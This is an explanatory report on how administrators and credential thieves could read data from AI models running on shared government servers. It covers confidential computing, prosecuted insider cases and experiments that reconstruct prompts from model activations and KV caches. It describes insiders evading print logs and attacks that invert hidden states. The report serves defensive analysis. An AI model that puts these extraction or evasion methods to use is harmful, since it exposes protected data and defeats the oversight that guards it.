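# Insider threats from system administrators to AI on shared infrastructure: the threat model for confidential computing in government

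## The threat and the terms needed to understand it

Confidential computing is a hardware technique for protecting data while software is processing it, even from the people who run the machine. It matters to governments because they have begun to use AI models on secret material, and those models often run on servers that several offices or programs share. An administrator of such a server can normally read everything in its memory, and so can an outsider who has stolen an administrator's credentials, such as a password or login key. Both count as insider threats here because both use access that the system grants.

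In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst asks a language model to summarize a classified report. The report is encrypted as it crosses the network, but software on the server decrypts it because the model can only work on readable data. While the model is working, a server administrator who is not cleared to see the report copies the machine's memory to a file. That file now contains the report, the analyst's question and whatever the model has written of the summary. The administrator has not had to break into anything, because copying memory is an ordinary way to diagnose faults.

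The setting is realistic because the US Department of Defense already runs AI on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's plans to change its supplier for that work.

A language model leaves numbers in memory as well as readable text. It turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes further numbers from them, step by step, until it produces the next word. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The server keeps some of the activations for earlier text in a store called the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. A model that looks things up also holds the documents it has fetched, which the analyst may never have typed or seen. Much of this data sits in the separate memory of an AI accelerator, the chip that does most of the arithmetic, which is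 usually a graphics processor (GPU). A copy of the server's main memory would miss that part, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that debugging functions such as memory dumps can expose data on the accelerator too.

### The layers of a shared server

One physical server usually runs several virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the software that creates them, divides the processor and memory among them and isolates them from one another. Engineers call the physical machine the host and each virtual machine a guest. The layers for the analyst's model are listed below, from top to bottom.

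| Layer | What it is | Who normally holds rights there |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | The program that loads the model, takes requests and returns answers | The staff who operate the model, and anyone with access to its logs |
| Guest system | The operating system inside the virtual machine | Guest administrators, such as engineers of the agency or of the model's supplier |
| Hypervisor | The software that runs the virtual machines | Host administrators: agency IT staff, cloud staff or contractors |
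| Host system | The physical server's own operating system and start-up software | The same host administrators |
| Hardware | Processor, memory, accelerators and their built-in software (firmware) | Technicians and repair contractors on site; manufacturers, through the chips and firmware they supply |

In the usual arrangement of these layers, software at a lower level can see and control everything above it, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. Passwords and permissions inside the guest therefore don't protect it from the host's administrator, who never has to pass through them. Linux developers Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that the host traditionally has unlimited access to guest data. The AI company Cohere tells its customers the same about infrastructure providers in its *Security Model*.

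A host administrator is a person who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor. That person may be a civil servant, an engineer at a cloud company or a short-term contractor. An attacker who has an administrator's credentials counts as one too, because the machine checks the credentials and not the person. Host administrators do not always need to log in to the server. Cloud operators also have what Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a control plane, a set of administration interfaces through which they can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services.

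A guest administrator has full rights inside the virtual machine that runs the model, and can read the analyst's report there even if the virtual machine is protected against the host. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the technique's industry association, notes that conventional virtual machines allow interactive logins, through which people can change the running system after it has started. The boundary between host and guest staff can also be unclear. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, observes that cloud companies often place their own software, such as monitoring agents, inside the customer's virtual machine.

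### Why ordinary encryption does not help

Security engineers classify data by where it is. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is crossing a network, and data in use is in memory or the processor while a program works on it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) sets out this division, and the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards institute, has a separate protection goal for each state (2024).

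Disk encryption protects data from someone who steals the disk, and network encryption protects it from someone who taps the cable. Neither protects the analyst's report once the server has decrypted it for the model to use. ANSSI likewise concludes that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction, even when both kinds of encryption are in place.

Keeping data encrypted during computation would solve the problem, but the cryptographic methods for this are not yet practical for AI models of useful size. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on encrypted values without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. Multi-party computation allows several machines to compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. Allen and colleagues cite a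 leading system of this type that takes about five minutes per token (a word or piece of a word) with LLaMA-7B, a small model, and at that rate a one-page summary would take days. The processor therefore has to work on unencrypted values, and the remaining option is to control who else can access them.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates so that the host's operating system and hypervisor should be unable to read or alter its memory. The consortium's 2022 analysis requires a TEE to provide "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change it, or change the code. These outsiders include system administrators, service providers and the owner of the infrastructure. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is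 called SEV-SNP. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would break the protection. On an ordinary server, it includes the host's operating system and the hypervisor. A TEE aims to remove both, but the processor, its firmware and everything inside the guest virtual machine remain.

The analyst's agency still needs to know that the analyst's report is going to such an environment and not to an ordinary virtual machine with the same name. Attestation provides that evidence. The hardware produces a signed attestation report listing the processor, firmware and software in use, and another party checks the signature and compares the contents with what it expects. The check is useful mainly when something depends on it. In key release, the owner keeps the data encrypted and hands over the decryption key only after the attestation report has passed a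 set policy. The service that checks the results and releases keys is called a key broker. A confidential virtual machine without attestation does not meet the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of confidential computing, because nothing withholds data from a misconfigured machine. The software matters as much as the processor. Allen and colleagues give the example of a medical question sent over a perfectly private channel to a program that forwards it to an insurance company.

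### Whose data, whose model, whose machine

Several organisations may have a stake in the analyst's request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish the data owner, who supplies the input and receives the output; the model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model; and the service provider, or infrastructure operator, which supplies the computers. In the analyst's case, the data owner is the agency, the model owner is probably an AI company, and the operator is either a cloud company or the agency's own IT department. The data owner wants to keep the report and the summary secret. The model owner wants to protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which may have been expensive to produce. The operator wants to be able to show both owners that it cannot see the data or the weights.

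Protecting these interests requires different checks. A TEE that shuts out the operator may still run the model owner's software, and unless the data owner can audit that software, the agency has to trust the model owner's assurance that the software does not save or forward the report. An agency that runs everything in its own data centre has fewer outside companies to worry about, but it still has to guard against an administrator who works for the same employer as the analyst and lacks the required clearance.

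A host administrator can also alter a workload, not just read its data. ANSSI's description of a malicious administrator includes modifying a workload before it starts and writing to its memory while it runs. Someone with those powers could replace the model with a doctored one or change a sentence of the summary, and the analyst would unknowingly pass on false information. For intelligence work, that may be worse than a leak. TEEs aim to prevent both reading and alteration.

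Confidential computing does not prevent the host from shutting down a workload. Reshetova and Bilbao write that the host keeps full control over the guest's processor time, memory and network capacity and can deny them at any moment, so their threat model excludes such attacks. Confidential computing therefore addresses the confidentiality and integrity parts of NIST's goal for data in use, but not availability. An agency that cannot tolerate an outage needs spare capacity elsewhere, preferably under different administrators.

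### The argument that administrator access should disqualify a system

Anand Kashyap's commentary *The missing component of government AI deployment* (Federal News Network, August 2026) begins with an administrator who has legitimate access and an attacker who has compromised a credential, neither of whom has to defeat a firewall. On most infrastructure, Kashyap writes, inspecting a system and reading the data that an AI model is processing "are the same action", because the data is in memory as plain text. Kashyap argues that a business might treat this exposure as one serious risk among others, but that for an agency with classified data it "should be disqualifying", since an intelligence workflow or a weapons component cannot depend on every administrator behaving well and every credential staying safe.

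The technical premise is sound for an ordinary server, as ANSSI and the Linux developers also say. The word "disqualifying" is harder to defend. Kashyap presents data in use as something that AI introduces "more than any technology before it", but databases and word processors also keep readable data in memory, and the consortium's 2022 analysis illustrates the problem with credit card details and medical records. Applied evenly, the rule would disqualify ordinary servers for all classified work. One could answer that a language model serving many offices gathers more secrets in one place than older programs did, which seems plausible, but Kashyap does not argue it. The commentary also does not consider the controls that an agency can place around its administrators, such as vetting, logging or two-person approval for sensitive actions. It gives a good reason not to rely on trust alone, but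 that is a weaker conclusion than a ban.

Kashyap's claim about the air gap, the practice of keeping a system off outside networks, is better supported. Kashyap considers this isolation necessary but says an administrator with a console login can still get at what the system is processing. The US Committee on National Security Systems (2015) officially defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves "only manually, under human control". This supports Kashyap's point, because the definition covers only links between systems and doesn't limit the rights of people inside one of them. An air gap does make the attack harder. A thief with a stolen password can no longer use it from abroad, and an insider who has copied the memory has to carry the file out. But air-gapped systems receive their updates and documents by hand, so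 some people have a legitimate reason to carry storage devices across the boundary. If the host administrator is one of them, the air gap is only a small obstacle to removing the file.

Kashyap is chief executive and co-founder of Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing. Fortanix's *How confidential computing protects government AI missions* advertises a joint product with the chip maker NVIDIA to government customers, and names air-gapped operation among their needs. The interest does not make the argument wrong. It is a reason to test the factual claims on which the argument rests:

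- A host administrator can recover the input, the internal computations and the output of a running model. Plain text in memory needs no further work. Activations and the KV cache are only numbers, and it takes experiments to find out how much of the text an attacker can get back from them.
- Rogue administrators and stolen credentials are a serious enough danger in government to justify the cost of a new architecture. Kashyap cites no cases.
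- Inside a TEE, even an administrator with "every credential available" cannot read the contents. ANSSI takes a different view: attackers have regularly circumvented these protections in the ten years since they appeared. "Every credential" would also have to include the guest administrator's, which opens the machine from inside.
- TEEs are "physically isolated regions of the processor". In the designs that ANSSI covers, the protected program shares the processor and memory with the host, and the separation comes from added mechanisms such as memory encryption.
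- Nobody can forge an attestation report in software. Allen and colleagues recount a counterexample, the ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let an attacker with no physical access extract secrets and forge reports.
- Attestation yields a "continuously generated" record of what was running. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the measurements mainly describe the state at launch, and attestation will not reveal a successful attack after that. Kashyap wants authorising officials, the government officers who formally accept the risk of letting a system process given data, to prefer such records to policy documents and periodic audits. How far they should depends on how much of the running system the record covers.
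- All of this works without an outside connection. Checking a report requires the manufacturer's certificates and current knowledge of which firmware versions are safe, and at an air-gapped site someone has to bring both in by hand and keep them up to date.

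## Case records of insiders with technical access in government

Kashyap cites no cases of rogue administrators, but US prosecutors have brought several cases against people who ran or maintained government computers. Whether confidential computing would have stopped them depends on how they reached the data. It protects against copying a server's live memory, which can expose data that none of the insider's accounts may open. It does little when an insider opens a stored file through a permitted account, because the system decrypts the file for that account.

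### Classified reports carried out by IT staff

In January 2026 a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones on five counts of passing on classified information and one of keeping it, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*. He was a systems engineer and IT specialist for a contractor that served US intelligence agencies, and held a Top Secret clearance. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, FBI agent Johnson (2026) describes him as a system administrator with access to the classified networks and databases that his job required. Johnson alleges that from October 2025 Perez-Lugones searched for intelligence reports without authorisation, pasted screenshots of them into unmarked Word documents and printed the documents. He allegedly also took handwritten notes and passed material to a Washington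 Post reporter who contributed to five articles based on it.

Perez-Lugones may have taken the screenshots to get around the printer's records. Workplace printers commonly log each file's name and who printed it, as The Intercept (2026) points out, and a picture pasted into a new document leaves no entry under the report's name. He also removed his name from document headers, the Department of Justice alleges. Investigators still reconstructed his actions. In one screenshot from October 28, Johnson writes, the cropping made one of a report's four bullet points illegible, and the Post's article three days later quoted only the other three. Johnson's account of what Perez-Lugones opened, captured and printed is detailed enough to suggest that the classified system had recorded it. Authorities also watched him at his desk. They arrested him on January 8, 2026, and found a classified report in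 a lunch box in his car.

Prosecutors told a court that Perez-Lugones had admitted mishandling classified information, according to CP24's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'* (2026). A judge later released him to home detention and barred him from using internet-connected devices, according to AlterNet's *Navy veteran accused of leaking classified info released by judge*. The charges are still allegations. The copying Johnson describes would have required no special skill. The administrator's job mattered because it gave him access to a wide range of reports.

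Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). His work included monitoring the agency's systems for the kind of conduct he later admitted (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer intelligence, describing his job as a "technical role" (quoted in ALXnow, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). The FBI received a tip about the email, and an agent posed as an official of that government.

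According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, Laatsch copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk over about three days and carried the pages out. He then left a thumb drive in a park containing typed documents marked up to Top Secret. Later in May he copied more pages and hid them in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on May 29, 2025, when he delivered them. Belmore reports that no foreign government received the material. Laatsch pleaded guilty in August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. He faces up to life in prison and is due to be sentenced on January 27, 2027. Copying by hand creates no print job or file transfer that could set off an alert, as someone in his position would probably have known. He was discovered through his own email, and neither account mentions a warning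 from the DIA's monitoring.

Prosecutors put more weight on administrator rights in the case of Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. Lemma "exploited his IT administrator access" to take Top Secret information out of a secure facility, a senior official said in the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). From 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, he conspired to pass dozens of highly classified documents, notes and photographs to Ethiopian officials, much of it about an armed conflict in Ethiopia. The material included maps and satellite images, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia, Faces Up to 22 Years* (2026). The State Department said in 2023 that it discovered the activity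 during a review of how it handled classified information, which began after an unrelated leak.

Lemma pleaded guilty on November 3, 2026 to conspiring to transmit national defence information and agreed to a prison term of between 120 and 262 months. The official's phrase does not show whether Lemma's administrator rights gave him access to files that his colleagues could not read, or whether his job simply put him at a terminal where many reports were available.

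### Databases deleted after a dismissal

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter did most of their damage after losing their jobs at a company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. The Record, citing Bloomberg, identifies the company as Opexus and reports that both brothers had access to its systems for agency audits and for tracking requests for government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

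Opexus fired the brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. Their access evidently still worked, because over the next several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, and write-protected databases to stop others from changing them. The Record reports a claim that some agencies permanently lost every FOIA request from a period of several days.

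The brothers had also misused their access before they were dismissed. On February 1, Muneeb asked for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through a portal of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination. Sohaib got it by querying the commission's database, and the password then gave access to that person's email. A database that returns readable passwords to a contractor has a serious design fault, because good practice is to store passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.

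Prosecutors also allege larger thefts. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, Muneeb stole copies of at least 450 people's tax records from a virtual machine. One minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system's logs. The later indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, also alleges that he transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled.

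Deletion on this scale is easy to notice, and investigators carried out a search warrant on March 12, less than a month later. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. His plea does not include the charge of stealing government records, so the theft of tax data remains an allegation. In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, which together carry up to 21 years in prison. The Department of Justice first announced that Sohaib would be sentenced on September 9. Its case page, updated in July, lists only a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, and does not name either brother. If that date applies to both, neither had been sentenced by early December.

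Ordinary precautions could have prevented much of this. Both brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack government computers. According to SC Magazine, Sohaib, then a State Department contractor, had tried to install a device in one of the department's buildings to collect data from its systems. Opexus told CyberScoop that its background checks had missed warning signs, and admitted mistakes in both hiring and dismissing the brothers. A company can prevent this kind of revenge without new processors by closing employees' accounts before telling them they have been dismissed.

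### Snowden and the NSA's reforms

Edward Snowden is the best-known administrator to have taken classified files. As a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, he copied documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. The House intelligence committee estimated in 2016 that he had taken about 1.5 million. It also found that he had abused his access as a systems administrator to search co-workers' personal drives on the network. He identified himself publicly through The Guardian days after the first articles appeared. US prosecutors charged him in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He has lived in Russia since then and has not stood trial.

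The NSA responded with a set of reforms called Secure the Net. The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven that dealt with privileged access (accounts with administrator powers) and reported in August 2016 that the agency had at least partly carried out four. One of the four required two people to be present in data centres and machine rooms, but staff did not consistently lock the server racks there. The NSA had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data between systems. It also had not fully introduced the technology for overseeing what privileged users did. Officials no longer had the spreadsheet containing their original count of privileged users, which made any reduction hard to demonstrate.

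The audit is ten years old and is poor evidence of how the NSA works today, but it bears on Kashyap's argument. After Snowden, the agency had the money, the expertise and a strong motive to restrict its administrators, and three years later it still had not finished. Such procedures depend on managers applying them to every account and room. That is a reason to want a barrier that hardware enforces, though it doesn't prove that hardware works better.

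### Stolen keys and borrowed accounts

An outsider can do similar harm with a stolen login or key. A 2024 review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied major cyber incidents, describes a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud email. A hacking group that the board linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, the data that shows a service that a user has already signed in. The email service accepted the forgeries. The group read the mailboxes of senior officials, including the commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's own staff discovered the intrusion because they had detailed logs and had written an alert for unusual mailbox access.

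How the group got the key is still unknown. In September 2023 Microsoft thought the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. That would have made this a theft of data in use. In March 2024 the company said it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

In a much smaller case, Nicholas Moore used stolen credentials to enter the US Supreme Court's electronic filing system on 25 days in 2023 and posted screenshots on Instagram, according to prosecutors. Bloomberg Law's *Tennessee Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking Supreme Court System* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The article does not suggest that the credentials gave him control of a server.

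Administrators may also lend their access to someone else as part of the job. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft relied on engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. The engineers could not log in to those systems themselves, so US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered commands on their instructions. According to ProPublica, many escorts lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a harmful command. The systems held sensitive data below the classified level. ProPublica did not identify a theft carried out this way. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

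The escorts passed background checks and used their own accounts, but this offers little protection if an escort doesn't understand what a command does. Whoever writes the commands effectively has the escort's access rights. An agency that counts only the people with administrator accounts will miss others who can act through those accounts.

### How common these breaches are

Public statistics do not separately count administrators who misuse government servers. The closest source is Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers organisations in many industries and countries. Stolen credentials gave attackers their first access in 22% of the breaches it analysed, excluding those caused by staff errors or misuse. Insiders who misused legitimate access caused well under a tenth of all breaches.

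These numbers support including stolen credentials in the threat model, but they are weak evidence of how often attackers gain control of a host. Most stolen logins belong to ordinary users. Administrators are also only some of the insiders counted, because that category covers any employee who abuses legitimate access, such as a clerk who looks up a neighbour's file. In classified work, how often incidents happen is also a poor guide to the harm they cause, because one person can do as much damage as Snowden did.

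### Whether encrypted memory would have stopped them

The table below applies the test to each case, assuming that the servers had been running confidential virtual machines and nothing else had changed.

| Case | How the person reached the data | Would encrypted memory have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perez-Lugones (alleged) | Opened reports on a classified system, then printed them or took notes | No |
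| Laatsch | Read information on a classified workstation and copied it by hand | No |
| Lemma | Took material from a secure facility, using administrator access in a way that is unclear | Probably not |
| Akhter brothers, deletions | Gave commands to delete databases | No |
| Akhter brothers, password | Queried a database | No |
| Muneeb Akhter, tax records (alleged) | Copied data stored on a virtual machine | Not without disk encryption as well |
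| Snowden | Searched and copied stored files, partly with administrator rights | No |
| Microsoft email intrusion | Forged logins that the email service accepted | No for the emails; unknown for the signing key |
| Supreme Court filing system | Logged in with stolen credentials | No |
| Digital escorts | Entered commands for engineers abroad; no known theft | Possibly, for attempts to read live data from the host |

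None of the thefts is known to have involved copying live memory. Most of the insiders used systems that were meant to show them data. A confidential virtual machine decrypts its memory for the programs inside it, and those programs send documents to any account with permission to open them. Perez-Lugones would still have had the reports on his screen, and Laatsch could still have copied documents by hand. The Akhters could still have deleted data, because encrypted memory does not stop a database from executing a valid command. Backups and prompt removal of access are better defences against such deletions.

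Confidential computing can, however, control the release of decryption keys as well as encrypt memory. If the drives Snowden searched had held only encrypted files, and a key broker had released the keys to approved programs but never to administrators, an administrator could have maintained the drives without being able to read the files. Ordinary file encryption could provide much of the same protection if someone other than the administrator held the keys. TEEs become more useful when the server has to process the files as well as store them, as an AI server does, because the files are then readable in memory.

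Public accounts of the allegation about tax records do not show whether Muneeb Akhter logged in to the virtual machine or copied its virtual disk from the host. If he logged in, he acted as a guest user, and protection against the host would not have stopped him. If he copied the disk, encrypting memory would still have left the disk readable. In that case, only disk encryption with a key the host could not obtain would have stopped him.

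A similar distinction applies to Microsoft's discarded theory about the signing key. A host that copies the memory of a confidential virtual machine should get only encrypted data. But if the operating system inside that machine writes its own crash dump, the dump contains readable data and can be moved like any other file. An agency would have to disable these dumps or encrypt them before they left the machine.

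The digital escort case best fits the purpose of confidential computing. Commands entered on the host should not be able to read a confidential virtual machine's memory, regardless of who wrote them or how little the escort understood. Escorts with accounts inside the guest could still expose its data. ProPublica described a risk rather than a known theft.

For an AI system, the closest parallel to most of these thefts would be an administrator opening stored files such as saved conversations, request logs or the documents that a model retrieves. Encrypting the model's memory would help little if the same administrator could read those files through a permitted account.

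### The absence of a public case involving a running AI model

There appears to be no public case of an administrator reading a running AI model's inputs, activations or outputs from memory. The AI tool in the Akhter case was only a source of advice about logs. The lack of public cases weakens any claim that the attack is already common in government, but one would also expect this lack if some attacks had gone unnoticed.

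Most of these cases became public because the insiders left conspicuous evidence. Perez-Lugones's alleged leaks appeared in a newspaper, Laatsch wrote to a foreign government, and databases disappeared in the Akhters' case. Copying memory leaves the original data unchanged, and an administrator can pass it off as routine maintenance, so criminal cases probably overrepresent careless insiders and visible damage. They also reflect the methods that were easiest at the time. Someone who can walk out with a notepad has little reason to search through a memory dump, although that could change if agencies made printing and copying harder.

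Secrecy hides other cases. An agency can withdraw a clearance or dismiss someone without announcing it, and may avoid a trial that could reveal how its systems work. When prosecutors do go to court, they may keep the details sealed. Johnson's affidavit about Perez-Lugones became public only after a court unsealed it, with parts blacked out.

Criminal cases also take time. More than three years passed between Lemma's arrest and his guilty plea, so a 2025 case involving an AI system might not be public yet.

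## Experiments on what can be recovered from a running model

No public case shows an administrator reading a running model's memory, so the evidence on what an administrator could learn from it comes mainly from laboratory experiments. These experiments concern the activations and the KV cache, because an administrator can read the prompt and the answer directly in an ordinary server's memory.

### The traces of one request

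Suppose the analyst asks a model on an unprotected server to summarise the classified report. The server's software divides the request into tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anyone with the vocabulary file can turn these numbers back into text. The GPU then converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Researchers call the vectors that leave each layer activations or hidden states. The KV cache holds further vectors, called keys and values, for each token from every layer. Finally, the server converts the model's output tokens into text and sends it back.

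| Trace | Where it is and for how long | Who can reach it on an unprotected server |
|---|---|---|
| Request text and any documents the system fetched | Main memory, until other data overwrites it | Host and guest administrators |
| Tokens | Main memory and GPU memory, for about as long | Host and guest administrators |
| Activations | GPU memory, usually for a fraction of a second | Guest administrators, and host administrators who can read the GPU's memory or traffic |
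| KV cache | GPU memory during a conversation; main memory, disks or other servers if the operator moves it | The same people, and storage administrators once it is on their disks |
| Output | Main memory, then the network connection | Host and guest administrators |
| Logs | Disks or a central logging service, often for months | Anyone with permission to read the logs |
| Crash files | Disks, until someone deletes them | Host or guest administrators, and support staff who receive copies |
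| Leftover GPU memory | The GPU, after a program ends and before something clears the memory | Administrators; on some older hardware, any user who could run a program on the GPU |

Logs require the least privilege to read, and they last a long time. According to *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), users of a hosted model have to send their prompts word for word, and the provider may keep them in persistent logs. A crash file may contain any of the other traces, because it copies the program's memory.

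Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also say that other tenants of the same server could read an unprotected model's data. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the subject. The hypervisor normally keeps tenants apart, so another tenant would need to exploit a flaw in that isolation.

In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These chips did not clear a small, fast working memory between programs, so an ordinary user's program could read what another user's program had left there. On one AMD graphics card, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a language model with seven billion weights, enough to reconstruct the answer. Manufacturers began releasing fixes, and current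 NVIDIA GPUs, which most large AI servers use, did not have the flaw. Agencies still have good reason to ask for evidence that a GPU clears its memory before another program uses it.

### The size of the KV cache

The KV cache is the largest trace of a request. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, which means that each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values for every token. Each key or value is a vector of 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has these dimensions. The cache for one token then takes

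2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes.

The first factor, 2, counts keys and values, and the last is how many bytes each number takes up. A document of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, leaves about 3.3 GB of KV cache, compared with about 50 KB as plain text.

When many people use a model at once, such caches fill the GPU's memory, and operators move some of them to main memory, disks or other servers. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that servers almost always store the cache and send it to each other unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the model's responses. For the same reason, it says, some services with TEEs deliberately keep the cache outside the protected area. The operator of such a service could not read the prompt in protected memory but could copy a numerical version of it from ordinary storage.

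The cache's size would do little to stop a thief. Some reconstruction methods need the cache from only one layer, which in this example is 4,096 bytes per token, or about 41 MB for the whole document. A thief who can run the reconstruction on the server needs to take out only the recovered text.

### Text from hidden states

An administrator needs to reconstruct request text from activations only when a design protects the text but exposes a later stage, for example by sending unencrypted activations from a TEE to an ordinary GPU. People have often defended such designs by assuming that a model's layers discard too much detail for anyone to recover the text.

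Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this assumption is wrong for the usual kind of language model. Let s and s′ be two prompts, θ the model's weights, and r the vector that the final layer produces for the last token. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

Two different prompts therefore never produce the same final vector, so in principle that vector determines the prompt. The theorem assumes that each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, and that the model's components are real-analytic, a strict form of mathematical smoothness. It also assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of ordinary steps.

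The proof considers the distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. Because this function is so smooth, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random choice has zero probability of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that training cannot move the weights into that set. A designer could still force two prompts to share a vector, for instance by giving two words identical starting vectors.

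The theorem treats the vectors as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In Llama-3.1-8B the final vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes almost 17 bits, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors. Some prompts must therefore share a vector, and the last vector alone cannot identify every prompt of that length. This matters less in practice because a server computes a vector for every token, and the attacks that work use all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not produce any either.

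Even if only one prompt fits, an attacker still has to find it. The search is manageable because the state at each token does not depend on later tokens. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore identify the first token on its own, then the second given the first, and so on. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, this takes at most V × N trials instead of V to the power N. With 128,000 possible tokens and a 50-token prompt, that is at most 6.4 million trials.

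Nikolaou and colleagues used this property to recover all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, in an average of 28 seconds each. They also recovered 10-token prompts without error from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about seven and eight billion weights. Earlier in 2025, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, had obtained similar results without the theorem. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens and recovered between 99.7% and 100% of them perfectly, depending on the layer. A 50-token text typically took about two minutes. Their method tolerated the small numerical differences that arise when two GPUs run the same calculation. In smaller tests, it also worked on texts of more than 200 tokens.

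A thief can use an imperfect recovery too. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a slower method on GPT-2 with 10-token prompts. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidates for each token. Most errors were in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. The calculated and stolen states stopped matching at the first incorrect token, so someone stealing a report this way would know which parts of the recovered text to trust.

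An attacker can also train a separate program to recognise tokens from their activations. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes such an attack on systems that divide a model among several parties. In one example with a limited number of queries, the attack reconstructed a sentence about a music video filmed in support of a song as "videos is filmed for supports of The song". Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, tested this type of attack on Qwen3-8B and recovered about 97.5% of the tokens in both prompts and responses. Their test favoured the attacker, who could train on up to 80% of each dataset and read the first layer's output, where recovery is easiest.

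Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". The results fit that description for someone who has the model's weights, so an agency should handle the hidden states computed from a secret report as it handles the report itself. Removing names or headings from the stored text would not help if the hidden states were still computed from the full version.

### Text from the KV cache

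Luo and colleagues considered an operator who has the KV cache and the weights but cannot see the activations while the GPU is using them. They tested seven models with one to eight billion weights on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. Their most effective attack compares the stolen cache with caches that the attacker's own copy of the model produces for candidate tokens. The attack needs the cache from only one layer, which can be any layer in the model.

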